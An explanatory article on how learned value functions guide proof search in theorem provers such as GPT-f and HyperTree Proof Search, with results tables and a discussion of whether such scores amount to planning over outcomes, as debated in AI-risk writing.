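# Do learned value functions in theorem provers value future outcomes?

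## What a prover's value function does and what is in dispute

Automated theorem proving is the field of computer science that builds programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. In formal theorem proving, the statement and the proof are both written in an artificial language, such as Lean or Metamath, that is precise enough for a second program, the verifier, to check every step. Checking a proof is the easier task. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) reports that a Metamath verifier takes several hundred lines of code. Finding a proof is hard because at almost every point the rules allow far more next steps than any program could try.

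Some provers use a neural network to help decide which unfinished proof to work on next. The network takes in an unfinished proof and returns a number, which it learned to produce from how earlier attempts ended. Researchers call such a network a value function or a critic. Its score summarizes where similar lines of work led before, and the program uses it instead of tracing where the current one leads. The question is whether a program guided by such a score values the future outcome, or has something closer to a mathematician's taste, an ability to recognize promising positions without picturing what comes after them.

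### Goals, tactics and the search tree

A goal is a statement to prove, together with the assumptions available for proving it. For example, a goal in Lean might be to prove that a − b = a, where a and b are natural numbers and b = 0 is an assumption. A tactic is a proof step that either closes a goal or replaces it with new goals. The proof is complete when no goals are left. The proof state consists of the goals that remain at a given point in the proof.

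Polu and Sutskever explain the procedure with a proof of 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, which defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. Their prover, GPT-f, works backwards from the goal. It can apply the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching A = C to the goal makes A 3 + 2 and C 5, but it doesn't determine B, so GPT-f must supply this middle term itself. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two new goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second follows in one step from the definition of 5. The first takes a few more steps, which are to write 2 as 1 + 1, regroup, and replace 3 + 1 with 4. Polu and Sutskever have a language model write the middle terms because mechanical rules are bad at finding them.

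The transitivity step is also legal with B = 6, which leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 6 and 6 = 5, neither of which can be proved. It is legal with B = 3 + 2 too, which leaves a trivial goal and the original one. The verifier accepts all these steps because it checks only whether a step follows the rules. Loops like this last one are common in practice. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which describes an open prover for Lean, reports that in one representative run 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path. The prover discarded those tactics.

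Goals and tactics form an AND-OR tree. At a goal, the prover may have several tactics to choose from, and it needs only one that works. For a tactic to work, the prover has to prove every goal the tactic creates. In the example, the choice between 4 + 1, 6 and 3 + 2 as the middle term is an OR, and the pair of goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5 is an AND.

*LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) gives the example of proving that n · m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. A tactic can split each of n and m into the case where it is zero and the case where it is the successor of some number, which produces four goals. A prover that treats these goals as separate can take them in any order and abandon the tactic as soon as one looks hopeless. But goals that share an undecided variable have to stay together. For example, Lean allows a prover to apply transitivity to 2 ≤ 5 and leave the middle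 number undecided, which gives the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Setting m to 7 satisfies 2 ≤ m but makes m ≤ 5 false, so the two goals can't be solved independently.

The tree quickly becomes too large to search completely. GPT-f samples up to 32 tactics for each goal it expands, so three levels can produce 32,768 sequences, or more if the tactics leave several goals each. Polu and Sutskever's standard search stops after 128 expansions, so whether it finds a proof depends heavily on which goals it expands.

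### The policy, the value function and what the number means

A learned policy proposes tactics for a proof state. A learned value function takes a proof state and returns a number that estimates how the rest of the attempt will go, so that the search can rank its open branches. One network can serve as both. In GPT-f and NanoProof, a marker after the text of the goal determines whether the model writes a tactic or returns a score.

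The definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The return is the total reward from a state to the end of the attempt. The value of a state s is the return one should expect:

V(s) = E[return | s, policy, search budget]

E is the average over all the ways the attempt might go when the terms after the bar are fixed. Those terms are the state the attempt starts from, the policy that proposes the tactics, and the prover's limit on expansions or computing time.

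The meaning of this average depends on the reward. If a finished proof gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the return is 1 for attempts that succeed and 0 for the rest, so V(s) is the probability of success from s. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, V(s) is minus the expected number of steps remaining. A state with a value of −4 is then, on average, closer to the end than a state with a value of −9.

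Probability of success and average number of steps can favour different branches, especially when the designers leave failed attempts out of the average. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds from state P, in two steps, while 99 in a hundred succeed from state Q, in six steps. Q has the higher probability of success, but successful attempts from P are shorter on average. A similar conflict could arise in practice, since Kripner and Straka train their critic on successful proofs. Their reward is minus the depth of the proof tree, which is the number of steps along its longest branch rather than the total number of steps. For example, suppose one step splits 3 + 2 = 5 into 3 + 2 = 4 + 1, which takes three more steps in a row, and 4 + 1 = 5, which takes one. The whole proof has five steps but a depth of four. Kripner and Straka chose depth to favour short proofs that split into separate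 parts.

A tactic succeeds only if the prover closes every goal it leaves, so the values of those goals have to be combined. If a tactic leaves two goals, and the prover closes one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, the tactic succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, provided the two are independent. GPT-f multiplies the scores of sibling goals this way. Step counts are added across siblings, and for depth only the deepest sibling matters. The independence assumption fails for goals that share an undecided variable, and it is slightly inaccurate whenever two goals share a search budget.

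V(s) depends on the policy and the budget as well as on whether the goal is true and how hard it is. Suppose the goal is 3 + 2 = 5, which is certainly true, and the policy finds the middle term 4 + 1 in one try out of ten and always finishes the proof from there. For this same goal and policy, the value is 0.1 with a budget of one try, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.65) with ten tries, and about 0.97 with 32.

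The same distinction appears in work on the board game Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), who describe the program AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, separate the optimal value of a position, which is the result under perfect play by both sides, from its value under a particular policy. They wanted the optimal value but approximated it by training their network on games played by their strongest policy. In mathematics, the counterpart of the optimal value would be provability, which no algorithm can decide for mathematics as a whole. A prover's value function always estimates how well some prover will do, so a low score may be due to a bad goal or a weak policy.

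### Amortized evaluation

The direct way to estimate V(s) is to run the policy from s to the end of the attempt a hundred times and average the results. This needs no training beyond that of the policy, but it takes a hundred complete attempts for each state.

Silver and colleagues compared this method with a network that gives its estimate in one forward pass (one run of the input through its layers). To train the network, they generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that their policy played against itself, and labelled each position with its game's result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the network's output v in proportion to the error z − v. If positions of a certain kind lead to a win seven times out of ten, seven adjustments push the output towards +1 for every three that push it towards −1, and it settles at the average result, 0.4. The network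 learns this average from many single games that started from similar positions, so nobody has to compute it for any one position.

A single pass through the trained network was nearly as accurate as playing out a hundred games with the same strong policy, and it took 15,000 times less computation. This is amortized evaluation. The designers use computation once, in training, to find out how states turn out, and afterwards the program scores a new state without exploring its future.

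The method can fail even when the training error is low. When Silver and colleagues first trained the network on complete games between human players, it memorized results. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so the network could predict the winner by recognizing the game. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on unseen games. With only one position per game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. Playing games out was still useful alongside the network. The strongest version of AlphaGo gave equal weight to the network's score and the result of a quick played-out game, and it won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

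Provers have even more reason than Go programs to amortize. A game of Go usually ends within a few hundred moves, with a winner, but a string of tactics can run on indefinitely, and most strings prove nothing. If one continuation in a thousand reaches a proof, a hundred played-out attempts will all fail about nine times in ten, and the estimate will be zero, the same as for a hopeless state. A network trained on attempts at thousands of related states has at least a chance of telling the two apart. Scoring a goal also takes little compute compared with the rest of the prover's work. To expand one goal, GPT-f writes 32 tactics, each typically hundreds of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model produces), with a forward pass for every token. Expansion therefore takes thousands of forward passes, while scoring the goal takes one.

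A prover computes a fresh score for each new state, but the network's weights determine how states map to scores, and that mapping changes only with further training. In this sense the score is a cached value that reflects how proof attempts went under the conditions of training.

### Planning, taste and the claim about capable thinking

In writing on AI safety, "consequentialist" describes a way of choosing and is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. According to *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, a system reasons this way when it takes an action because it predicts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. To do so, it must predict the result of each option, rank the predicted results, and choose on that basis. A chess program that searches many moves ahead qualifies, even though it deals only with chess.

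Arbital also describes systems it calls pseudoconsequentialist. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle, and may simply repeat what won before. As long as the game stays the same, an observer can still explain the program's moves by the victory they lead to, and predict its behaviour well.

Taste is a quick judgement that a line of work is promising, made without spelling out where it leads. A mathematician with taste may drop an approach after a glance without being able to name the step at which it would have failed. Taste is harder to distinguish from planning when a program has learned its quick judgements from results. The forum post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* tries to sort AlphaGo's parts into these two categories. It describes the value network as an estimator of expected utility,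 the played-out games as an estimator of consequences and the policy network as a pattern-matcher, and expresses surprise that adding the policy network makes the program stronger. Commenters suggested that the policy network helps by narrowing the search to moves worth examining.

The distinction between AlphaGo's policy network as pattern matching and its value network as being about consequences is less sound than the puzzle it led to. Silver and colleagues describe the two networks as having much the same architecture, and both go from a board to an output in one pass. If matching patterns keeps the policy network from being about consequences, it is not obvious why the same wouldn't apply to the value network. They do differ in training, since the policy network that guides AlphaGo's search learned from the moves of human experts and the value network learned from who won.

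Whether a prover's value function values future outcomes matters in debates about AI risk because some people claim that thinking, past some level of difficulty, has to involve planning over outcomes. If they are right, nobody can build a system that is brilliant at intellectual problems but has no machinery for pursuing goals. Mathematics is the natural test because it is hard and has no obvious connection to goals in the physical world. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* grants that multiplying large numbers takes no consequentialism, but argues that proving difficult theorems does at some level of complexity, because the prover has to plan which thoughts are likely to be more fruitful than others. This planning concerns consequences for the proof, and the essay treats whether the prover also considers effects in the outside world as a separate question.

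In a 2021 written dialogue, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers who disagree about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, argued over the same example. Ngo's intuition was that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the real world, and he thought mathematics was much more a matter of pattern recognition than, say, running a company. Yudkowsky replied that "human math is very much about goals", since people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. He allowed that one might build a mathematician out of something like the language model GPT-3, but thought it would need an outer framework to direct the search, as in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. He conceded that such a framework might be powerful without being reflective, and that a superhuman prover that is not an agent seemed plausibly much easier to build than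 other kinds of powerful AI.

So the two were closer on theorem proving than their general positions suggest, and they differ partly over how to describe the component that directs the search. In provers with a value function, one can inspect that component. It scores unfinished proofs, which is very nearly estimating which thoughts will be fruitful. Someone who holds that capable thinking must plan over outcomes can call the score a forecast of an outcome, learned because the problem required one. A doubter can reply that the network runs once, represents no sequence of future steps that anyone has specified, and still works. Both assume that strong provers depend on such scores, but not all do. Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, which Kripner and Straka rank among the strongest, treat a proof as text for a large language model to write.

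### Content, role and sensitivity

The argument tends to stall because "it predicts the outcome" combines several claims. Asking the same three questions about every prover separates them.

The question of content is which future event the score predicts, which can be found by looking at the training label. A network called a critic may be trained on whether the prover will close the goal within its budget, how deep the shortest branch-by-branch proof from there is, or whether a human expert would have written the step. These are different events, or not future events at all. As the examples above show, the answer depends heavily on details such as how failed attempts are treated. The answer also has to mention the policy and the budget, because a label made from one prover's attempts depends on chance and on that prover's limitations as well as on the goal itself.

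The question of role is whether the score affects the prover's choices. A network can predict outcomes very accurately without influencing any decision. In much of reinforcement learning, a critic is used only during training, to help estimate which actions did better than expected. In a prover, the score might determine which goal the search expands next, break ties, or slightly adjust a ranking determined mostly by the policy. Comparing searches with and without the score would show its effect. Polu and Sutskever's GPT-f allows this comparison because it can also order goals by the policy's own confidence in the tactics that led to them.

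A value function is sensitive to outcomes if its score changes when the outcome changes. Arbital gives the standard illustration of insensitivity. Natural selection built organisms around behaviour that used to lead to offspring, and when birth control broke that link, the genes it had favoured did not change in response. Psychologists test animals for sensitivity by outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward worthless after the animal has learned to work for it and check whether the animal stops before it can relearn. In proof search, Metamath allows a similar test. It lets a proof use only theorems that come earlier in its library, so the same goal can be one step from closed at one place in the library and many steps away at another. A program that played the goal out would encounter this difference. Whether a learned score changes with it has to be established for each prover, and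 separately for the network and the search, because a tree search that keeps failing in a branch can lower its estimate of that branch while the network's score for every state in it stays the same.

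## GPT-f: predicting whether a goal will be proved and how long the proof will be

OpenAI built GPT-f, a prover for Metamath, in 2020 and used finished searches to train its value function to predict whether the prover would prove a goal. For GPT-f's 2022 successor, which works in Lean, OpenAI used finished searches to train the value function to predict how many steps the rest of a proof would take. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's later prover, also uses this kind of target.

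Earlier provers also had learned scores. *Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) describes a Metamath prover whose techniques include deep networks for estimating provability. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) defines the output of Holophrasm's provability network as the probability that an expression appears in the proof of the target theorem. According to *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020), the prover rlCoP trained both a policy and a value function on positions from its own searches. GPT-f uses one language model for both tactics and scores, so Polu and Sutskever could add a value function by adding training examples, without changing the network.

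### Ranking goals by the policy's confidence

GPT-f runs a best-first search. It keeps a queue of open goals and expands the one at the front by sampling 32 tactics. It drops duplicates and tactics that the verifier rejects, then adds the goals produced by the remaining tactics to the queue. Polu and Sutskever ran four such searches per theorem in most of their experiments, each with 128 expansions.

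The first version of GPT-f orders its queue of goals by cumulative log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the language model gave to the tactics on the path from the theorem to the goal. This sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that whole sequence of tactics. Suppose the model reached goal A with three tactics, each of probability 0.5, and goal B with a single tactic of probability 0.2. A's sequence has probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the prover expands B first, even if A is one tactic away from being proved. Each further tactic lowers the sum, so the search tends to expand shallow goals before deep ones.

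This total reflects how the prover reached a goal and includes no separate estimate of what will happen next. If a tactic leaves one trivial goal and one false goal, both get the same total. The ranking is still useful because the policy learned to imitate human proofs, and a tactic that a human would probably have written is often a good one. However, the total doesn't draw on the outcomes of the prover's own attempts.

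### The outcome objective

After a search, the outcome objective labels each goal P if the prover closed it, even if the final proof doesn't need it, and N if it is still open. The model learns to predict this letter from the goal's text. A new goal's score is the probability the model gives to P, multiplied across sibling goals.

This score predicts something narrower than whether the theorem will be proved. Suppose a tactic splits a theorem into A and B, and B is false. The goals under A can still have scores near 1, because the product includes only goals that came from the same tactic. The prover may keep expanding goals under A even though no proof can use the result. Holophrasm's target was closer to measuring whether a goal was useful, since a goal counted only if it appeared in the proof of the theorem.

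The score also doesn't depend on how many steps a proof needs. A goal that the prover can close in one step gets the same score as a goal it can close just as reliably in twenty. The looping step from the earlier example leaves a trivial goal and the original one. If the model gives the trivial goal a probability of 1 and the original 0.9, the product is 0.9, the same score the original goal had before the wasted step.

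To produce the labels, Polu and Sutskever began with a model that could only write tactics and ran it on the training theorems, ordering the queue by log-probability. They labelled the goals from these searches, added the proofs it found to the examples of tactics, and retrained the model on both kinds of data. The retrained model then searched the training set again, with the value function ordering the queue, and these searches provided data for another round. They included failed branches only in the value function's data. rlCoP had used failed attempts to train its policy as well, and *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* reports a significant improvement from leaving them out of the policy's data.

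Each round took about 20,000 GPU-hours of searching. When the model overfitted the training theorems, later rounds performed much worse. Polu and Sutskever suspect that its predictions on those theorems became too optimistic and the search explored too little. They stopped training as soon as the error on separate validation data reached its minimum.

### What the score added in Metamath

Retraining on newly found proofs could improve a prover even without a value function, so Polu and Sutskever ran the rounds with and without one. Their model with about 700 million parameters initially proved 42.56% of the roughly 1,000 validation theorems. After two rounds of retraining on new proofs, it proved 43.15% without the value function and 47.21% with it, a difference of about 40 theorems. For a model with 160 million parameters, the corresponding figures were 38.34% and 40.70%.

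The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the queue's ordering. One network does both jobs, so learning to predict outcomes may also have changed the tactics it generates. By the second round, the value function had also influenced which proofs entered the training data. That influence can't explain the gap after the first round, when the data still came from searches ordered by log-probability and the larger model already scored 44.59% with the value function against 42.23% without it. The value function's scores seem to have affected GPT-f's choices and led it to find more proofs.

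Good ordering should matter most for long proofs. Polu and Sutskever generated arithmetic exercises in which a nine-digit division takes 93 steps on average, which leaves few expansions to spare in a search of 128. The larger model solved 32% of the division exercises before the rounds and 47% after two rounds, with the same 100 generated division proofs in its training data both times. They don't report a result on these exercises without the value function, so some of the gain may come from the other new proofs.

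For the final test, Polu and Sutskever raised the limits to 256 expansions and 32 searches per theorem. GPT-f proved 56.22% of the held-out theorems, compared with 21.16% for the previous best system, Wang and Deng's MetaGen-IL. Most of that gain came from things other than the value function. MetaGen-IL also had a network for scoring goals, and a 160-million-parameter model with no value function had already reached 29% on the validation set. Polu and Sutskever attribute about 11 points to pre-training, 4.6 to the rounds with the value function, and about 9 to the additional computing time at the end.

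Almost all of the last gain came from running more searches. With four searches per theorem, doubling the number of expansions raised the validation result only from 47.21% to 47.29%, while going from four searches to 32 brought it to 56.50%. This is probably because GPT-f removes a goal from the queue after expanding it. If the right tactic isn't among the 32 tactics it samples, it usually can't try that goal again until a new search. Whether GPT-f closes a goal therefore depends heavily on sampling luck, which also affects the outcome labels.

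### The proof-size objective

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) replaced the outcome label with an estimate of proof length for the Lean prover. The model reads a Lean proof state, which can contain several goals, so the prover no longer needs to multiply the scores of sibling goals. Proof length is the number of tactics, with a compound tactic counted as one. This measures the prover's own work and leaves out the substantial searches that some Lean tactics run. For example, the prover closed one problem adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad with a single call to a tactic for inequalities.

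The model sorts states into 11 buckets, numbered 0 to 10. Bucket 0 is for states that the prover never finished, as if their proofs were infinitely long. Bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 steps, and buckets 2 to 10 divide up the shorter ones, with the shortest in bucket 10. To score a state, the prover takes the probability that the model gives to each bucket, multiplies it by the bucket's number, and adds up the results. The printed formula then divides by the number of buckets:

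v(g) = (1/11) × (p₀ × 0 + p₁ × 1 + … + p₁₀ × 10)

Polu and colleagues state that a model certain of bucket 10 gives the maximum score of 1, but their formula gives 10/11, or about 0.91. Dividing by 10, the highest bucket number, would give 1. Polu, Han and colleagues (2023) kept both the formula and the stated maximum in the conference version, although they corrected a different term in the same sentence. The error doesn't affect the search, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the queue.

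For a worked example, take the earlier states P, which the prover finishes in one attempt in a hundred, in two steps, and Q, which it finishes in 99 attempts in a hundred, in six. If buckets 2 to 10 are equally wide, each covers a little over two steps, so two steps fall in bucket 10 and six steps in bucket 8. A model that predicts these chances correctly gives:

- P: (0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10) / 11 ≈ 0.01
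- Q: (0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 8) / 11 = 0.72

Q comes first by a wide margin because failed attempts count as zero instead of dropping out of the average.

The buckets also determine how much proof length matters. A state that the prover is certain to finish in 25 steps scores 1/11, about 0.09. A state with a 20% chance of a very short proof and an 80% chance of no proof scores 2/11, about 0.18, so the prover expands it first. This order would be wrong if the aim were only to prove the theorem and the budget allowed 25 more steps. The score is the average of a payoff that the designers chose partly to steer the prover towards shorter proofs, not a probability of success or an expected length.

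Over the later rounds of training on mathlib, Lean's main library, the share of training theorems the prover could prove rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof length fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. Polu and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the score from that of retraining on the proofs found. They also note that the prover often left useless steps in its proofs, such as rewrites that change nothing.

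### What counts as a failure

A statement labeled P or given a finite proof size is provable, because a verifier has accepted a proof of it. A statement labeled N or put in bucket 0 may or may not be provable. Suppose GPT-f tries two middle terms for 3 + 2 = 5, 4 + 1 and 2 + 3. The second leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 2 + 3 and 2 + 3 = 5. If the prover finishes the 4 + 1 branch and stops, 2 + 3 = 5 is still open and gets an N, the same label as the false goal 6 = 5.

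This especially affects the Lean prover's data, because Polu and colleagues discarded searches that failed to prove their theorem. All the negative examples are therefore states that the prover left unproved in searches that succeeded by another route. Polu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these states were provable but the search had not prioritized them. This error can compound, because when the prover ranks a provable state low and doesn't get to it, the state is labeled a failure and the next model learns to rank similar states low.

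Both teams merged repeated searches in a way that has the opposite effect. When the same goal appeared more than once, GPT-f's data kept the label P if any search had produced it, and the Lean data kept the shortest proof. If a prover has a 0.1 chance of closing a goal in each search, the goal has about a 0.65 chance of a positive label after ten searches, but the chance of closing it in the next search is still 0.1. The labels therefore record the best result so far, while a textbook value function predicts the average. Polu and Sutskever also labelled every goal from the human-written training proofs as P, whether or not GPT-f could close it.

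Apart from those human examples, the score predicts whether this prover will succeed with its own policy, its own budget and its earlier ordering of the queue. A low score for a true statement can be correct and useful, since the prover would waste expansions on a provable goal that its policy can't handle.

### Results in Lean and transfer to competition problems

Polu and colleagues tested the Lean prover on held-out theorems from mathlib and on the validation half of the miniF2F benchmark, which has 244 problems from mathematics competitions. They compared a model that had learned only to write tactics, and whose queue was ordered by log-probability, to a retrained model that used one of the two learned scores instead. Every search had 512 expansions and eight tactics per expansion. The table gives the share of statements proved in one attempt (pass@1) and within eight attempts (pass@8).

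| Model and ordering of the queue | mathlib pass@1 | mathlib pass@8 | miniF2F pass@1 | miniF2F pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics only, log-probability | 46.7% | 57.5% | 28.4% | 33.6% |
| Retrained, outcome score | 55.6% | 65.9% | 28.3% | 34.7% |
| Retrained, proof-size score | 56.3% | 66.3% | 28.5% | 35.5% |

We can't attribute the whole 9.6-point rise on mathlib to the value function, because the retrained model had also learned from new proof steps, taken from proofs that the first model found. The table has no row for a model trained on those steps without a value function. In the Metamath experiments, two rounds of new proofs alone added 0.6 points for the larger model and 3.6 for the smaller one, so the new steps' share of the mathlib rise could be small or substantial. The table does include both learned scores, and switching from outcome to proof size added 0.7 points on mathlib.

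In *DT-Solver*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared different scores on mathlib using the same policy. They rebuilt the earlier provers because no code was available. Ordering by log-probability proved 47.9% of the theorems and the outcome score 47.6%, so the learned score gave no advantage in their version. But their search differs from GPT-f's. It can return to a goal and sample more tactics, and it uses the policy's probabilities alongside the score, which may leave less for a value function to correct. Their outcome score was also a weak predictor, distinguishing promising states from unpromising ones with 63.6% accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that a single state contains too little information. When they trained a different network on both the current state and the previous one, accuracy rose to 69.4%, but the prover still proved only 49.6% of the theorems. They attribute the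 small gain partly to the policy, which often fails to generate the right tactic even when the score leads the search to the right state.

On miniF2F, the retrained model with the proof-size score gained 0.1 points in a single attempt, which is less than one problem, and 1.9 points in eight. Polu and colleagues conclude that a value function trained on mathlib has limited transfer to competition problems. Mathlib is mostly general theorems and lemmas, with very few exercises, so the network had trained on little that resembled the benchmark. The score works well on familiar statements but adds little on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if the network had stored how certain kinds of state turn out but had no general way to predict how a new state will.

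The score could also be accurate on miniF2F and still have few chances to help. Many competition problems that are laborious for people take one call to a powerful Lean tactic, and the order in which the prover tries goals hardly matters when a proof has one step. Polu and colleagues also found that their prover could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, so many of the remaining problems may have been out of reach under any ordering. Pass rates alone can't show whether the score was poor or just had few chances to help, but measuring how well it predicts success on miniF2F states would.

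Further training improved the results. After eight more rounds on mathlib, pass@1 on miniF2F rose from 28.5% to 31.3%. It reached 33.6% when the rounds also included 5,600 generated inequalities and 327 textbook and competition problems that the team had written in Lean without proofs. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reported 41.2% for the corresponding result with eight attempts, up from a previous best of 29.3%. These rounds retrained the policy along with the value function, so they don't show how much the score itself improved. The improvement also came through relearning, which an outcome devaluation experiment rules out by design.

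Transfer to goals that the network hasn't seen is a different property from sensitivity to a changed outcome for the same goal. GPT-f's network can't respond to some changes in outcome because it receives the text of the goal but not the search budget or the goal's place in the Metamath library. When Polu and Sutskever went from four searches per theorem to 32, the chance of proving many goals rose, but the same trained network necessarily gave each goal the same score as before. The score is also the same whether or not a one-step proof is available at the goal's place in the library.

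The Lean prover's network also receives the name of the theorem being proved, which Polu and colleagues added as a hint about the theorem's position in mathlib. They describe the name as a weak substitute for information about available theorems and definitions, which is missing from the model's input. The score for a goal could therefore differ between two places in the library, but only to the extent that the network has learned to associate names with what is available there.

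## HyperTree Proof Search: learning scores from the search itself

When a search ends, GPT-f's outcome objective labels every goal still open as a failure, even if the search was one step from closing it. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta (2022) replaced that label with an estimate that the search itself computes. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* describes their search algorithm, HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), and Evariste, the prover that uses it. They ran Evariste on Metamath, Lean and Equations, a small environment they built in which the prover rewrites equalities and inequalities with 219 elementary rules. The Equations test set has 160 identities, such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x).

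### Selection, expansion and back-up

HTPS stores its search as a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can lead to several nodes. Each node is a goal, and each link is a tactic that connects a goal to all the subgoals left to prove after applying it. HTPS repeats three steps until it proves the theorem or reaches its limit.

In the selection step, HTPS starts at the theorem, picks a tactic, moves to every goal that the tactic leaves, and picks a tactic for each of those. It stops at goals that it has already solved or hasn't yet expanded. The result is a partial proof, and proving its open goals would complete it. Holophrasm follows only the goal that looks hardest after each tactic. Lample and colleagues object that this can overlook another goal that may look easy but be impossible. Following every goal is practical because most tactics leave only one or two.

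On Metamath and Lean, HTPS picks the tactic t at goal g with the highest value of

Q(g,t) + c × P(t|g) × √N(g) / (1 + N(g,t))

Q(g,t) is the average value that earlier passes found for the tactic, or 0.5 if the search hasn't tried it. P(t|g) is the probability the policy gives the tactic, N(g) and N(g,t) count the visits to the goal and to the tactic, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the policy gives one tactic a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1. The likelier tactic has an average value of 0.1 after nine visits, and the other has 0.4 after one. The second term is about 0.16 for both, so the totals are 0.26 and 0.56, and HTPS picks the tactic with the lower policy probability.

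In the expansion step, the policy writes between 8 and 48 tactics for each open goal in the partial proof, and the verifier runs them. A goal becomes solved when one of its tactics leaves nothing to prove or leaves only solved goals. It becomes invalid when the verifier rejects all its tactics or all of them lead to invalid goals. A true statement can therefore become invalid if the policy writes no usable tactics for it.

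The back-up step passes values from the ends of the partial proof to the theorem. A solved goal has the value 1, an invalid goal has 0, and the value function scores the rest. In Lample and colleagues' example, a tactic splits the theorem into A and B. The tactic for A leaves two goals, one that the prover has just solved and one that scores 0.1. The tactic for B leaves one goal that scores 0.4. A's value is therefore 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, B's is 0.4, and the theorem's is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The tactic applied to the theorem had one earlier visit with a value of 0.5, so its average falls to (0.5 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.27, and HTPS is more likely to try a different tactic on the next pass.

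### The product rule and its assumption

Lample and colleagues interpret a goal's value as the probability that the prover can solve it. When the prover must solve several goals, they multiply the values. A tactic that leaves three goals at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 is therefore worth 0.405, less than a tactic that leaves a single goal at 0.45. Under a rule that judged each tactic by its hardest goal, as AlphaProof's does, the first tactic would score higher, at 0.5 against 0.45.

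*Nazrin* (2026), which describes a later Lean proof tool, credits HTPS with pioneering this use of products. GPT-f had already multiplied the scores of sibling goals, but only within one tactic, so it could keep working further down under a false goal's siblings. HTPS multiplies scores all the way up to the theorem, so a false goal's low score lowers the value of the tactic that produced it, and the search shifts away from the siblings as well.

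The product is correct only if the prover's success on one goal is independent of its success on the others, which Lample and colleagues say they assume for simplicity. Suppose two goals each have a 0.5 probability of being proved, and both depend on whether the policy proposes the same lemma. They succeed or fail together, so the true probability of proving both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. In Lean, HTPS avoids one violation of the independence assumption by keeping goals that share an undecided variable in one node.

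Research on game-playing programs had examined the same assumption. Chi and Nau (2013), in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, show that a product is right when the results of sibling positions are independent, and that taking the best sibling's value is better when the results are closely linked. When they tested both rules on the board game kalah, the product rule won at four of six search depths, but it lost at five of six in a variant where a player with no move skips a turn instead of ending the game. Errors in the scores also compound when the scores are multiplied. If ten goals each have a true probability of 0.9 and the network gives each 0.8, the product is 0.11 instead of 0.35. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (2013) found that multiplying did better, relative to other rules, when the estimates were more accurate.

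There is little evidence on whether these choices suit theorem proving. In *The Mathematical Game*, Pierre, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2023) tested several search algorithms in Holophrasm on 200 Metamath theorems. A search that multiplied values but followed one goal at a time proved 138 of them with a limit of one minute per theorem. Their adaptation of HTPS did worse, which they attribute to the time needed to expand every goal, but it improved the most when they allowed more time. They used Holophrasm's older networks and limits of a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about Evariste.

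### Soft and hard targets

When a search ends, HTPS turns its goals into training examples for the value function. Solved goals get the target 1 and invalid goals get 0. Any other goal gets a soft target, the average value Q of its most favoured tactic, if the search visited the goal often enough. Otherwise HTPS leaves it out.

For example, suppose the search stops before proving goal X. The best tactic for X leaves one goal, Y, and the network scores Y at 0.9 because the prover usually closes goals like it. The soft target for X is then about 0.9. Lample and colleagues also trained a version with hard targets, which are 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others, as in GPT-f. The hard target for X is 0, the same as for a false statement.

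A soft target can reflect a goal's distance from a proof as well as its chance of being proved. During training, HTPS draws many of its search settings at random, including a factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1 that shrinks values as the search passes them up the tree. With any factor below 1, a goal far from a proof gets a lower estimate than a nearer goal that the prover is just as likely to close. The network therefore probably learned a mixture of probability and distance.

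### What the value function added

To measure how much the scores helped, Lample and colleagues trained a version that had no value function and instead gave every open goal a value of 0.5. The table compares this version with those trained on the two kinds of target. The Metamath rows give the share of theorems the prover proved within eight attempts. The Equations row gives the share of identities it proved at least once during training.

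| Test set | Soft targets | Hard targets | No value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | 68.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Metamath, test | 57.4% | 57.4% | 52.2% |
| Equations, identities | 78.1% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

The value function with soft targets added 5.2 points on the Metamath test theorems, 3.8 on the validation theorems and 12.5 on Equations. Even without this function, the search favors partial proofs with fewer open goals because it multiplies the goals' values, so three open goals at 0.5 are worth 0.125 and one is worth 0.5. The gains therefore come from something beyond counting goals, though some may come from better tactics, as with GPT-f.

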